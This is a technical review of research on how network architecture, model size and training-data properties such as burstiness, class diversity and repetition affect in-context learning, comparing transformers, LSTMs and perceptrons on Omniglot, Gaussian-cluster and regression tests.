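# How model architecture and size change the training data needed for in-context learning

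## Training data, in-context learning and the tests used to measure it

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to solve a task from examples in its current input, without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Given the line "dax: red, wug: blue, dax:", a large language model will usually continue with "red", though that pairing is unlikely to have appeared in its training data. With in-weights learning, the network answers from associations that training stored in its weights. Large language models also do this, for example when they name the capital of Egypt with nothing in the input to help them.

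In-context learning drew attention because language models acquired it without anyone training them for it. Earlier researchers had trained networks to learn from a few examples by posing a new task in every training sequence, so that only the examples could help. Language models are instead trained to predict the next word in ordinary text. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked whether the ability came from the architecture, since it had appeared just as transformers replaced recurrent networks, or from the statistics of the data. Text contains a very large number of rare items, and it is bursty, meaning that a rare name, once it has appeared, tends to appear again soon. Transformers trained on image sequences with these two properties began to learn new classes from examples, while recurrent networks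 trained on the same sequences did no better than chance.

Architecture is a moderator when it changes how strongly another factor, such as burstiness, affects in-context learning. For example, architecture moderates the effect of burstiness if more burstiness raises in-context accuracy by thirty points in one architecture and by two in another. If one architecture scores ten points higher than another at every level of burstiness, it is better at the test, but the effect of burstiness is the same in both. Size can also be a moderator, even when final accuracy doesn't show it. A larger network may need more distinct training tasks before it stops relying on the ones it has seen, or it may start learning in context at a different point in training. Moderation is hard to assess when a network scores at chance at every level of burstiness, because the data had no effect over the range tested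 but other data might have worked.

### How earlier inputs reach a prediction

A transformer stores a separate key and value for every earlier position and reads from them through attention. The current position produces a query vector, and the match between the query and each key determines how much of the corresponding value is added to the current position. Gu and Dao point out in *Mamba* (2023) that attention does not compress the context at all. As a result, memory use grows with the length of the input, and the computation needed for training grows with the square of that length.

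A recurrent network reads one item at a time and stores information about earlier items in a state of fixed size. At step $t$, it computes a new state from the previous state and the current input, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, and predicts from $h_t$ alone. The LSTM and the GRU are recurrent networks with learned gates that control what enters the state and what is removed from it. Before a query arrives, the network must already have stored the information needed to answer it, in the same limited state as everything else it retains.

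A state-space model also has a fixed-size state, but its update is linear: $h_t = \bar{A}h_{t-1} + \bar{B}x_t$, with output $y_t = Ch_t$. Linearity allows all the steps to be computed in parallel during training. In older state-space models the matrices are the same at every step, which makes the layer equivalent to a convolution, a weighted sum of past inputs in which each weight depends only on how long ago the input came, not on its content. Mamba (Gu and Dao) computes $\bar{B}$, $C$ and the step size from the current input, so it can store some inputs in the state and ignore others. The state size of such a layer is the number of channels times the number of state values per channel, which is different from its parameter count.

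A multilayer perceptron takes the examples and the query together as one long vector and passes them through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. It has no components designed for sequences. Each position has its own weights, so what the network learns about the second example does not carry over to the fifth. In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2024) trained such networks on two of the tests described below. Their main experiments used the same number of examples in every input.

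Most accounts of in-context learning in transformers start from the induction head, an attention head (one of the parallel attention units in a layer) that completes repeated patterns. After the sequence A, B, ..., A, it finds the earlier A and promotes B. It cannot do this alone, because B and the second A at first share no information, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, breaks the work into four steps:

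1. In the first layer, B attends to the item just before it, using position.
2. That layer writes the content of A into unused directions of B's representation.
3. In the second layer, the later A looks for positions whose stored content matches its own, and finds B.
4. The second layer copies the content of B to the later A, where the output layer reads it.

Larger models have more complicated circuitry, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, reports that they still retrieve by matching a repeated item. With image-label pairs, A is an image and B is its label. Two drawings of the same character are never quite identical, so the match in the third step has to tolerate differences.

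### The Omniglot test

Chan and colleagues built their test from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence consists of eight image-label pairs and then a query image, and the network has to give the query's label. Each character keeps the same integer label throughout training, so a network can do well by memorizing which label goes with each character. Conventional few-shot training reshuffles the labels in every sequence, which leaves the context as the only source of the answer.

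The experimenters then mix two kinds of sequence. In a bursty sequence, the query's class appears three times among the eight pairs. A second class also appears three times, so that a network cannot succeed by naming the most common label, and two others appear once each. In a non-bursty sequence, all the images are drawn at random. With 1,600 classes, the query's class appears among the eight pairs in only about one non-bursty sequence in 200, so the context is close to useless. P(bursty) is the share of sequences that are bursty.

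After training come two separate tests:

- **In-context learning.** The context holds two characters that the network has never seen, with four drawings of each. One gets the label 0 and the other the label 1, at random for every sequence. The query is another drawing of one of them. Scoring compares only the network's outputs for 0 and 1, so chance is 1/2.
- **In-weights learning.** The context holds eight different training characters with their usual labels, and the query is a ninth. Nothing in the context helps. The answer may be any label from training, so chance is about 1/1600.

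In a bursty training sequence, the Hebrew letter gimel might have the label 412 and the Greek letter psi the label 87. The context contains gimel three times, psi three times and two other characters once each, and the query is another gimel. A pure memorizer recognizes the letter and answers 412. A pure in-context learner finds the images that resemble the query and copies the label that follows them, which is also 412. Both answers are correct, so the training loss does not distinguish between the two strategies.

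Two tests can distinguish an in-context learner from a memorizer. In the first, the context shows one character four times with the label 0 and another four times with the label 1. Neither character appeared in training, and the query is a new drawing of the first. The in-context learner answers 0. The memorizer has no stored label for the character, so its choice between 0 and 1 doesn't depend on the labels in the context, and it is right half the time. In the second test, which measures memory, the query is gimel and the context contains no gimel. The memorizer correctly answers 412, the label it stored in training, while the in-context learner copies one of the eight labels in the context, all of which are wrong.

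The in-context test is harder than it looks because the network has to override associations it learned in training, when the labels 0 and 1 belonged to real characters.

Both strategies give the right answer on bursty sequences, so the test measures which one a network tends to use. Chan and colleagues call this a bias, since neither strategy is wrong. A different kind of training data tests whether a network can learn in context at all. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses both kinds. In its first setting, the labels are fixed and every sequence is bursty, much as in 2022. A network that fails here may lack the ability to learn in context, or may have memorized the labels because that was easier to learn. In its second setting, each sequence contains four drawings of each of two characters, only the labels 0 and 1 are ever correct, and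 no character has a fixed label, so memorizing labels cannot solve the task. Success here shows that the network has the ability. Comparisons between architectures that overlook this difference in training data can wrongly seem to contradict one another.

### What the data did in transformers

The standard network in the 2022 experiments was a transformer with 12 layers and about 830,000 parameters, trained for 500,000 steps together with a small image encoder. As P(bursty) rose, in-context learning improved and in-weights learning got worse. In some runs, in-context learning appeared early and then faded with further training.

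With P(bursty) held at 0.9, Chan and colleagues also raised the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, which improved in-context learning and reduced memory for the training classes. Each class appeared less often, which may explain part of the decline in memory, but the network with 1,600 classes was still much slower to memorize at an equal number of exposures per class. Rotating and mirroring the drawings raised the number of classes to 12,800 and improved in-context learning further. Some characters look the same after a rotation or reflection, so a few near-identical images carried different labels. This ambiguity may account for part of the gain, since in-context learning also rose when the researchers gave each class several possible labels and kept the choice consistent only within a sequence.

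In-context learning tended to increase with variation within a class, which surprised the experimenters. At the lowest level of variation, each class consisted of a single image. At the middle level, they added random pixel noise to that image, and at the highest, they used all 20 drawings by 20 people. More variation makes the whole problem harder, but it favored in-context learning because it hurt memorizing more than it hurt matching.

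In all these experiments one kind of learning grew at the expense of the other, but training on skewed class frequencies could produce both. Under a Zipf distribution the class of rank $x$ appears with probability proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$, where the exponent $\alpha$ sets the skew. With 12,800 classes and $\alpha = 0$, all classes are equally rare, and the network learned in context and memorized nothing. High skew produced the reverse, but at $\alpha = 3$, where the three most common classes supply 97% of the data, even memory for the ten most common classes suffered. At $\alpha = 1$, roughly the skew of natural languages, the network kept a high level of in-context learning and also remembered the ten most common classes. It did not memorize the rare classes at any exponent. The balance at $\alpha = 1$ is somewhat fragile. When Chan and colleagues scored the in-context test over all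 possible labels instead of just 0 and 1, these networks did relatively worse because they were less likely to answer with a label from the context.

These results started the field's interest in burstiness and class counts. They come from one image collection and one small family of networks, and the balance point may well depend on both.

### Gaussian clusters

Reddy replaced the drawings with random vectors, which removes the image encoder and makes every property of the data a number to set. Each of $K$ classes has a centre $\mu_k$, a random vector in 63 dimensions. An item of that class is

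$$x = \frac{\mu_k + \varepsilon\eta}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}},$$

where $\eta$ is fresh random noise and $\varepsilon$ sets the variation within the class. The classes share $L = 32$ labels, so with $K = 1024$ about 32 classes map to each label. A sequence has $N = 8$ item-label pairs and a target to classify. Burstiness here is a count, $B$, the number of times that each class in the context appears there. A separate quantity, $p_B$, gives the share of bursty sequences and corresponds to P(bursty).

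The memory test draws the target and the context items independently, so the target's class almost never appears in the context. Two tests measure in-context learning. The first uses new classes with newly drawn centres. The second keeps the training classes but swaps their labels, and counts an answer as correct only if it follows the swapped label. A model that has only memorized the training labels fails both. Tong and Pehlevan ran both tests on transformers and perceptrons and found that the two tests gave practically the same accuracy.

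A transformer with only two attention layers, one head in each, followed by a small classifier, reproduced the 2022 pattern. More classes, more burstiness and more variation within classes favoured in-context learning, and a Zipf exponent of 1 allowed both in-context learning and memorization. Reddy suggests that the two develop independently, at different speeds, until one brings the loss close to zero and leaves the other nothing to learn from. More classes and more variation slow memorization, and more copies in the context speed up the matching that in-context learning relies on. If so, a network's architecture could matter just by changing one of the two speeds.

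Reddy's small network eventually memorized if any sequences were non-bursty ($p_B < 1$), whereas Chan and colleagues' 12-layer transformer learned in context at $p_B = 0.9$. Reddy argues that this happens because a pure in-context learner fails on the non-bursty sequences and so never reaches the lowest possible loss. But the same is true of the Omniglot data, on which the larger network still learned in context. The two studies differ in data, optimizer and network, so the disagreement cannot be attributed to size.

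### Regression with a finite pool of tasks

The remaining test uses linear regression, so it has no classes. A task is a weight vector $w$, and each example is a pair $(x, y)$ with $y = w \cdot x$ plus noise. The network sees several pairs that share one $w$ and must then predict $y$ for a new $x$. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) drew a pool of $k$ weight vectors once, before training, and took the $w$ for every training sequence from that pool. The pool size, $k$, is the task diversity. Their standard setting has 8 dimensions, up to 16 examples and noise with variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$.

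*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that the literature uses "task diversity" to mean either the number of tasks of one kind (many different linear regressions) or the number of kinds (linear, quadratic and so on). The finite-pool experiments vary the number of tasks of one kind.

The attraction of regression is that the best possible predictions are known exactly. If the task really does come from the pool, the best estimate after $n$ examples is a weighted average of the pool's vectors, known as the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE:

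$$\hat{w}_{\text{dMMSE}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j)^2\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{k}\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - w^{(l)}\cdot x_j)^2\right)}.$$

Vectors that fit the examples well get nearly all the weight. If the task can instead be any vector from a standard normal distribution, the best estimate is ridge regression, which fits a line to the examples and shrinks it slightly towards zero:

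$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y.$$

The rows of $X$ are the example inputs, and the vector $y$ holds their outputs.

A one-dimensional case shows the difference. Suppose the pool contains two weights, $-1$ and $+1$, $\sigma^2$ is still 0.25, and we want the prediction at $x = 3$. The true weight is $+1$, and the first example is $(1, 1)$, which happens to have no noise. The weight $+1$ fits this example perfectly. The weight $-1$ has an error of 2, so its exponential factor is $\exp(-4/0.5)$, about 0.0003, and the pool average of the weights is 0.999. Ridge estimates the weight as $1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8$. The table continues the calculation and adds a task that is not in the pool.

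| True weight | Examples | dMMSE prediction | Ridge prediction | Noise-free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (in the pool) | (1, 1) | 3.00 | 2.40 | 3 |
| +1 (in the pool) | (1, 1), (2, 2) | 3.00 | 2.86 | 3 |
| +2 (new) | (1, 2) | 3.00 | 4.80 | 6 |
| +2 (new) | (1, 2), (2, 4) | 3.00 | 5.71 | 6 |

On the familiar task, dMMSE gives the correct answer after one example, when ridge is still less accurate. On the new task, ridge approaches the correct answer as it gets more examples, while dMMSE settles on the closest task in its pool and stays there however many more it gets.

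Raventós and colleagues measured the average squared difference between a trained network's predictions and those of each formula, on both pool tasks and new ones, to see which solution the network had learned. Their transformers matched dMMSE when the pool was small and ridge when it was large, including on tasks outside the pool. The diversity threshold lies between these two regimes. Longer training on the same pool moves the network away from ridge if the pool is below the threshold and closer to ridge if it is above. For their 8-layer transformer, the threshold was between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks, or roughly 16,000 to 33,000.

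Tong and Pehlevan treat dMMSE as the in-weights solution and ridge as the in-context solution. The parallel with the Omniglot test is useful but loose, because dMMSE uses the examples to choose among stored tasks, whereas the Omniglot memorizer ignores them. Another difference is that the two strategies achieve the same training loss on bursty Omniglot sequences, but in regression with a finite pool of tasks, dMMSE always has the lowest achievable training loss. A transformer that behaves like ridge has therefore not reached that minimum, which is why it can handle new tasks.

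### Exact repetition

Burstiness in the Omniglot test means that another drawing of the query's character appears in the context, whereas a word that recurs in text is usually the same token. Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) tested whether this difference matters in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*. They trained a 12-layer transformer on the bursty Omniglot sequences and then on a version in which copies of the query image replaced the other drawings of its class. In-context accuracy was higher with exact copies and decayed less over training. A single copy was enough, even without high burstiness.

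Exact copies produced in-context learning on three harder image datasets where burstiness alone produced none: CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101, which contain photographs, and DTD, which contains textures. The gains were smaller on recordings of brain activity (EEG), where chance accuracy was 33%. On three unseen EEG datasets, burstiness alone gave 33% to 34%, while exact copies combined with deliberately scrambled labels gave 38%, 40% and 48%.

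Bratulić and colleagues explain this through the induction head, which has two parts. One stores the previous item and the other finds a match so that the stored item can be retrieved, and neither is useful without the other. An exact copy makes matching trivial, so storing can develop first. Attention patterns in a smaller three-layer network fit this account, since a clear previous-token head appeared only when the training data contained copies. Comparisons between architectures also need to account for the encoder. In the same experiments, replacing the image encoder with a pretrained one made memorizing easy, and in-context learning failed to appear even though the transformer was unchanged.

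Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, studied how repetition in the training data affects the speed of learning. They distinguish repetition within a context (burstiness) from repetition across samples, where some items are over-represented in the training set as a whole. In a simplified model of attention, the time before rapid learning begins is proportional to $T\sqrt{d}/B$, for a context of length $T$, inputs of dimension $d$ and $B$ appearances of the relevant item. More repetition therefore reduces this time, much as a shorter context does. In small transformers trained to look up the value that goes with a key, repetition within the context made the ability emerge up to four times sooner, and repetition across samples up to twice as soon. Too much repetition, however, hurt learning. If the query's key appears several times in the context,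 naming the most frequent value is often correct, and the network may learn that shortcut instead. The second triple in the Omniglot sequences guards against this shortcut. *Contrast Matters* (2026), which extends the idea from repeated items to degrees of similarity in real language tasks, likewise finds that the examples in a context must contrast with each other for a model to do more than copy labels indiscriminately.

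Natural text has plenty of exact repetition. Bratulić and colleagues found that windows of 2,048 tokens contain, on average, about 1.5 to 25 repeated strings of 10 to 20 tokens, depending on the corpus and string length. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that whether induction heads form depends strongly on how often pairs of adjacent tokens recur and how reliably the first token predicts the second.

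It is less clear how much of a language model's in-context learning depends on such repetition. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained language models with a billion parameters. For one of them, they left out of the loss every token that the model could have predicted by copying from an earlier matching pair, which removed 31.7% of the training signal. After 5,000 steps, this model repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for a normal model and 93.5% for one with the same number of tokens left out at random. But at the end of training, it did nearly as well as the normal model (19.5% against 20.6%) on 34 tasks that call for an answer not given in the examples, such as naming a country's capital after seeing two other countries with theirs. When the right answer was kept out of the examples entirely, it did better than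 the normal model, by 22.1% to 15.1%. The main comparison uses one training run per condition, but a larger pair of models showed similar trends.

The Omniglot and Gaussian-cluster tests both include the correct label in the context, so they measure in-context learning by copying, which training on exact repetition encourages. In regression tests, the network must produce a number that is not in the context, so a network that does badly on the other two tests may still do well on regression.

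## Networks without attention trained on the same data

Burstiness and a large number of classes led transformers to learn in context. To test whether the same data would also lead a network without attention to do so, Chan and colleagues replaced the transformer in their Omniglot experiment with a recurrent network. They kept everything else the same, including the image and label encoders, the loss and the training sequences, which had 1,600 classes and a P(bursty) of 0.9.

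### Recurrent networks on the Omniglot test

The experimenters compared 2-layer and 12-layer versions of a transformer, an LSTM and a vanilla RNN, the simplest kind of recurrent network, which has no gates. A badly chosen learning rate alone can make a network fail, so they trained each of the six versions 15 times. For every run they drew a new peak learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.1 and a warm-up period of 1 to 10,000 steps, during which the learning rate climbs to its peak.

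Only transformers scored above chance on the in-context test, although 60 of the 90 runs used a recurrent network. Chan and colleagues describe the networks as matched in depth, hidden layer size and number of parameters, but the parameter counts match only loosely. The 12-layer transformer has 831,479 parameters and the 12-layer LSTM has 627,959, about a quarter fewer. With 2 layers, the counts are 331,639 and 297,719. These differences are unlikely to explain why the recurrent networks never scored above chance.

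Chan and colleagues reject a seemingly more likely explanation, that the recurrent networks could learn in context but were biased toward memorizing, which works just as well on bursty sequences. With such a bias, they should have remembered the training classes better than the transformers, which got many of their answers from the context. But the transformers' scores on the memory test were similar or slightly higher.

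This argument rules out a simple trade-off between the two kinds of learning. It doesn't show that recurrent networks are unable to learn in context, because a network can lean towards memorizing and also be slow at it. A third possibility is that the recurrent networks learned something like guessing between the labels that repeat in a sequence, as networks in two later experiments did. In a bursty sequence, two labels appear three times each, and one of them is correct. A network that picks one of these two at random, without comparing any images, is right on half of the bursty sequences, which is 45% of all training sequences at this P(bursty). It still scores at chance on the in-context test and fails the memory test.

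The recurrent networks were also trained on only one mixture of data. The experiment found a large difference between architectures on that mixture, but it didn't test how recurrent networks respond as burstiness or the number of classes rises, so it can't show whether architecture changes the effect of either property. In a later comparison, some recurrent networks did learn in context on the Omniglot test, so the failure in 2022 was not a fixed limit of the architecture.

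### A rule-learning task for networks and people

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, varied the training data for transformers, LSTMs, feed-forward networks (multilayer perceptrons) and people. The context in their task alternates seven items with seven labels, and the correct label for an item comes three steps after it. If the context includes "cat, 8, boat, 1", the label for the cat is 1. During training, a copy of the query item always appears in the context and each item keeps the same label, so a learner can either apply the rule or remember the label.

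The experimenters drew the queries from a Zipf distribution with an exponent $\alpha$ between 0 (no skew) and 4, where one item makes up 92% of the queries. The in-context test uses new items. In the memory test, the query is a trained item and the context contains only new ones. Both tests have ten possible labels, so chance accuracy is 10%. In a third test, a trained item appears in the context, but the rule gives it a different label from the one it had in training. This test shows whether a learner relies on the context or on memory when the two conflict.

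The transformer follows Reddy's two-layer design and is very small. The classifier on top of the attention layers has two layers of 16 units. The items are random vectors in 8 dimensions, with extra dimensions to mark position. Training lasted 5,000 steps of 128 sequences each, and the experimenters trained 30 networks for each value of the exponent $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0$, the transformers scored nearly 100% on the in-context test and at chance on the memory test. With $\alpha$ above 1, they did little better than chance on new items, and at $\alpha = 4$ their memory scores were close to 100%.

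The LSTM and the feed-forward network each had two layers and the same total number of parameters as the transformer. They trained on the same data, with the same positional information. Both learned the training task easily, but neither learned in context reliably under any of the distributions. Success in training means little at high $\alpha$, where a network can nearly succeed by remembering a handful of labels. The difference between architectures is more informative at $\alpha = 0$, where almost every transformer learned the rule from the same data.

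Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield also tried an LSTM that received the query first. In the standard order, the query comes after the seven pairs, so an LSTM has to store all of them. With the query first, it could in principle store little more than the query until the copy arrives, then count three steps. This version did not learn in context reliably either, so limited state capacity is probably not the only reason for the failure.

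The experiment also tested a Zipf exponent of $\alpha = 1$, where Chan and colleagues had found a balance between the two kinds of learning. In the rule task, about half of the transformers trained at this exponent learned the rule, and the rest stayed at chance on new items. Across all exponents, 6.7% of the transformers beat chance on both tests, but on new items these networks had only learned to name a random label from the context, which raises the expected score from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 7. Networks with up to ten layers and four heads per layer did no better at combining the strategies. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield conclude that an average over many networks can hide that each one has adopted a single strategy. But when half of the queries came from a uniform distribution and half from one with $\alpha = 2$, 31 of 50 transformers did well on both tests.

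People responded to the data much as the transformers did. They saw pictures and digits in a ring, with the query in the middle, and had to discover the rule from feedback over 150 trials. Those who got a new picture on every trial later scored 86% on the in-context test and 7% on the memory test, while those who trained at $\alpha = 4$ scored 17% and 97%. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield point out that the brain resembles a recurrent network more than a transformer, but people could look back at the whole ring while they worked out the answer, whereas an LSTM reads the sequence only once. In a version that tracked where people looked, those who had learned the rule first found the copy of the query and then moved three steps on to its label. The transformer's two attention heads perform the same two operations in the opposite order.

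People who trained on diverse queries first and repetitive ones later kept the rule, but transformers lost it as they began to memorize.

### LSTMs that learn in context

LSTMs learn new classes from examples when they can't succeed in training any other way. *Active One-shot Learning* (2017) builds such training data from Omniglot. Each episode (one training sequence) draws three characters at random, rotates each by a random multiple of 90 degrees and randomly assigns each to one of three label slots.

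*Concept Learning through Deep Reinforcement Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (2018) reports an LSTM's accuracy on episodes with five characters, where guessing would give 20%. The LSTM reached 49.5% with one example of a character and 63.6% with four. Its accuracy was well above guessing and rose with each further example, so it was using the context. A network with an added external memory did better.

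LSTMs can also learn in context after training on plain next-token prediction. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) trained LSTMs and transformers on synthetic text from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states with fixed transition probabilities, and each state produces a token. In this dataset, GINC, a hidden state combines one of ten "entities" with one of ten "properties", and a table gives the token for each combination. Similarly, real biographies tend to move from a person's name to a nationality and then to an occupation, while the person stays the same.

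Xie and colleagues use the word "concept" for the order in which the properties tend to follow each other. Each of the 1,000 training documents follows one of five concepts for 10,240 tokens. A test prompt contains up to 64 short examples from a single concept, separated by a delimiter, and the network has to predict the last token of a final, unfinished example. The prompts differ from the training documents because each new example interrupts the previous sequence.

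The table shows results for 64 examples of ten tokens each, at three vocabulary sizes. A larger vocabulary makes the task easier because fewer hidden states share each token, so the network can better tell which state produced it.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy, 50 tokens | Accuracy, 100 tokens | Accuracy, 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 60.2% | 67.4% | 92.8% |
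| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 81.2% | 84.6% | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 84.7% | 88.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM, 6 layers | 28 million | 95.8% | 95.8% | 99.2% |

The LSTM did best at every vocabulary size, with the fewest parameters. It trained for ten passes over the data and the transformers for five, which may have helped it. But it did not predict the text better overall. With 50 tokens, its validation loss was 1.35, compared with 1.33 for the two larger transformers.

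Xie and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's advantage comes from its similarity to a hidden Markov model, and the mathematics makes this plausible. Let $b_t(\theta, h)$ be the probability, after $t$ tokens, that the text follows concept $\theta$ and is now in hidden state $h$. When the next token $o_{t+1}$ arrives, the best possible predictor updates these probabilities by

$$b_{t+1}(\theta, h) \propto p(o_{t+1} \mid h) \sum_{h'} p(h \mid h', \theta)\, b_t(\theta, h').$$

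The update needs only the previous probabilities and the new token, so it has the same form as a recurrent network's update. With five concepts and 100 hidden states, the predictor keeps 500 probabilities, however long the prompt is, and never has to go back to an earlier token. In the Omniglot test, by contrast, the network has to connect a new image with its label and retrieve that label later.

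The GINC result also concerns a limited kind of in-context learning, in which the network uses the examples to identify which of five familiar concepts applies. This is similar to how the dMMSE estimator in regression picks a weight vector from its pool. When Xie and colleagues gave a 4-layer transformer prompts from five new concepts, in-context learning failed. The LSTM's high scores therefore show only that it can recognize a known task from examples, not that it can learn a new one.

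Even on this kind of text, the LSTM doesn't always outperform the transformer. *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* (2024) reports that the transformer was more accurate on GINC with shorter examples. With three-token examples, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 42.6% without any examples to 37.7% with 64, while the transformer's rose from 50.2% to 65.1%. When the examples were five tokens long, eight of them raised the LSTM's accuracy from 69.2% to 76.1% and the transformer's from 80.5% to 84.7%. The example lengths differ from those in the table, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

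### Perceptrons and Mixers as task diversity grows

Tong and Pehlevan tested networks with neither attention nor a recurrent state, including plain multilayer perceptrons and the MLP-Mixer. The Mixer alternates between recombining the numbers within each position, using the same weights at every position, and mixing information across positions. The weights that mix across positions are fixed, whereas attention weights depend on how well a query matches a key.

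Tong and Pehlevan compared the architectures by total training computation, not by the number of parameters or steps. In regression, the perceptrons trained for up to 2,048,000 steps and the transformers for up to 600,000. In classification, the perceptrons trained for up to 128,000 steps and the transformers for up to 16,000. Every step used 128 newly generated sequences, so the supply of training data was unlimited. They expect that the unlimited data favoured the perceptrons, and that transformers would do better if data were scarce.

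When every regression sequence has a new weight vector, a network cannot memorize the tasks. Given enough computation, perceptrons, Mixers and transformers all came close to the error of ridge regression, the best achievable. Transformers were somewhat more accurate when computation was limited, but the results for the three architectures overlapped considerably. In the Gaussian-cluster classification task, with 2,048 clusters and four copies of each class in the context, all three reached almost zero loss, and perceptrons did slightly better when computation was limited.

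The experiments more relevant to training data used a finite pool of $k$ tasks. With a small pool, the transformer, the perceptron and the Mixer all matched dMMSE, which relies on the training tasks. As $k$ grew, all three switched quickly to matching ridge regression, and so could handle new tasks. The transformer switched at a somewhat smaller $k$ than the other two. In classification, transformers and Mixers began to learn in context with somewhat fewer clusters than perceptrons, and transformers also needed less burstiness.

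In these experiments, more diverse training data moved every network from memorizing towards in-context learning, but the amount of diversity required depended on the architecture. At diversity levels between the transformer's threshold and the perceptron's, the transformer learned in context while the perceptron memorized. Anyone who tested only at those levels would wrongly conclude that perceptrons can't learn in context. The difference between the thresholds was modest in these tasks, and Tong and Pehlevan leave open how the threshold depends on architecture in general.

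In 8-dimensional regression, plain perceptrons failed to learn in context when there were more than 26 examples, and with longer contexts their error approached that of a network that always answers zero. Mixers stayed close to the best achievable error even with very long contexts, and transformers generally did too, though less steadily. Since Mixers also lack attention, its absence can't explain the perceptrons' failure. A more likely cause is that perceptrons have separate weights for every position, while a Mixer reuses the same weights within each position. This matters because estimating the regression weights means combining products of inputs from all the examples. Context length alone doesn't explain the failure, since the perceptrons' loss in classification hardly changed as the context grew.

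### Why perceptrons failed in one experiment and succeeded in another

Feed-forward networks did not learn the three-step rule from context, but perceptrons did learn to classify Gaussian clusters from context. In both cases, the network received item-label pairs as one long vector, the items were random vectors in 8 dimensions, and memorizing would have solved the training task. The table lists the main differences between the two cases.

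| | Three-step rule | Gaussian clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the context | 7 | 8 |
| Query's class in the context | 1 exact copy | 4 noisy versions |
| Other classes in the context | 6 | 1 |
| Possible labels | 10 | 32 |
| Layers | 2 | 2 to 8 hidden layers |
| Network size | Parameter count of a very small transformer | 64 to 1,024 units per hidden layer |
| Training steps, 128 sequences each | 5,000 | Up to 128,000 |
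| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The rule itself is unlikely to matter for a perceptron, which starts with random weights from every input to every hidden unit and doesn't encode which inputs are neighbours. Moving the labels by three places only renumbers its inputs, whereas a person or an LSTM may find it harder to link an item with a label three steps away than with the next one. The number of examples can't explain the failure either, since seven pairs is far below the length at which perceptrons broke down in regression.

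How a network receives its items can matter a great deal, although it doesn't distinguish these two experiments. Boix-Adsera and colleagues proved in 2023 that a perceptron can't generalize to unseen symbols if each symbol is a vector of zeros with a single 1 in its own slot. Suppose the task is to say whether two symbols are the same. Nothing in training connects the slot for an unseen symbol A in the first position with the slot for A in the second, so on average the network gives the same output for the pair AA as for AB.

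Tong and Pehlevan found that the obstacle disappears if the symbols first pass through an embedding, a matrix that turns each one into a dense vector of numbers. They trained a perceptron with four hidden layers and no attention on half of a set of symbols and tested it on the other half. More diverse data again produced a more general solution. With more than about 500 symbols in the full set, the perceptron did substantially better than chance on the unseen half, and with more than about 4,000 it was almost perfect.

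Burstiness may better explain the opposite results. In the cluster task, half of the context belongs to the query's class and the network has to distinguish only two classes, whereas in the rule task it has to find a single copy among seven items. Perceptrons needed more burstiness than transformers before they learned in context, so they may fail on the rule task because its data is bursty enough for a transformer but not for a perceptron.

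Size and training time probably contributed as well. Perceptrons in the cluster task were stuck guessing between the two labels in the context until they were given enough computation to find the correct solution. A network that stops training before then can look unable to learn in context. The cluster experiments allowed up to 25 times as many steps as the rule experiment, but the rule experiment's learning rate was a hundred times higher, so the step counts exaggerate the difference in training.

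In another of Tong and Pehlevan's tasks, perceptrons with at most four hidden layers learned within 8,000 steps to identify which of five points lay closest to a query point, using less computation than transformers. Here, too, only one item matches, but the five points were evenly spaced around a circle and came in clockwise order, so the position of the first determined all the others. When the experimenters scrambled the order after training, neither the perceptrons nor the transformers generalized well. The perceptrons had solved an easier problem than searching an arbitrary list for a match, so their success does not clearly count against either explanation.

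The two experiments differ in the number of copies of the query, the size of the network and the length of training. Reducing any of these would make in-context learning less likely, and the experiments don't show how much each contributed. A direct test would train the larger perceptrons on the three-step rule for longer, then raise the number of copies separately.

### Ability and tendency

LSTMs seem able to learn in context, but they don't seem to do so when memorizing would also work. They learned new characters from examples when labels changed in every episode, but did not learn from examples when labels stayed fixed, in the 2022 Omniglot experiment and in the rule task. The experiments also differ in other ways, such as the number of classes in the context, so the change in labels may not be the only cause of the different results.

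LSTMs did poorly on the memory test in 2022, which Chan and colleagues took as evidence that LSTMs are not merely biased toward memorizing. If LSTMs can learn in context but tend not to, those results need another explanation. Reddy's account, in which two kinds of learning develop at different speeds, could provide it. An LSTM may memorize no faster than a transformer and learn much more slowly to match a query with earlier items. It would then memorize first when labels are fixed, while changing labels would give it time to learn matching. LSTMs would therefore memorize by default without being especially good at it. The available experiments fit this explanation but do not test it directly.

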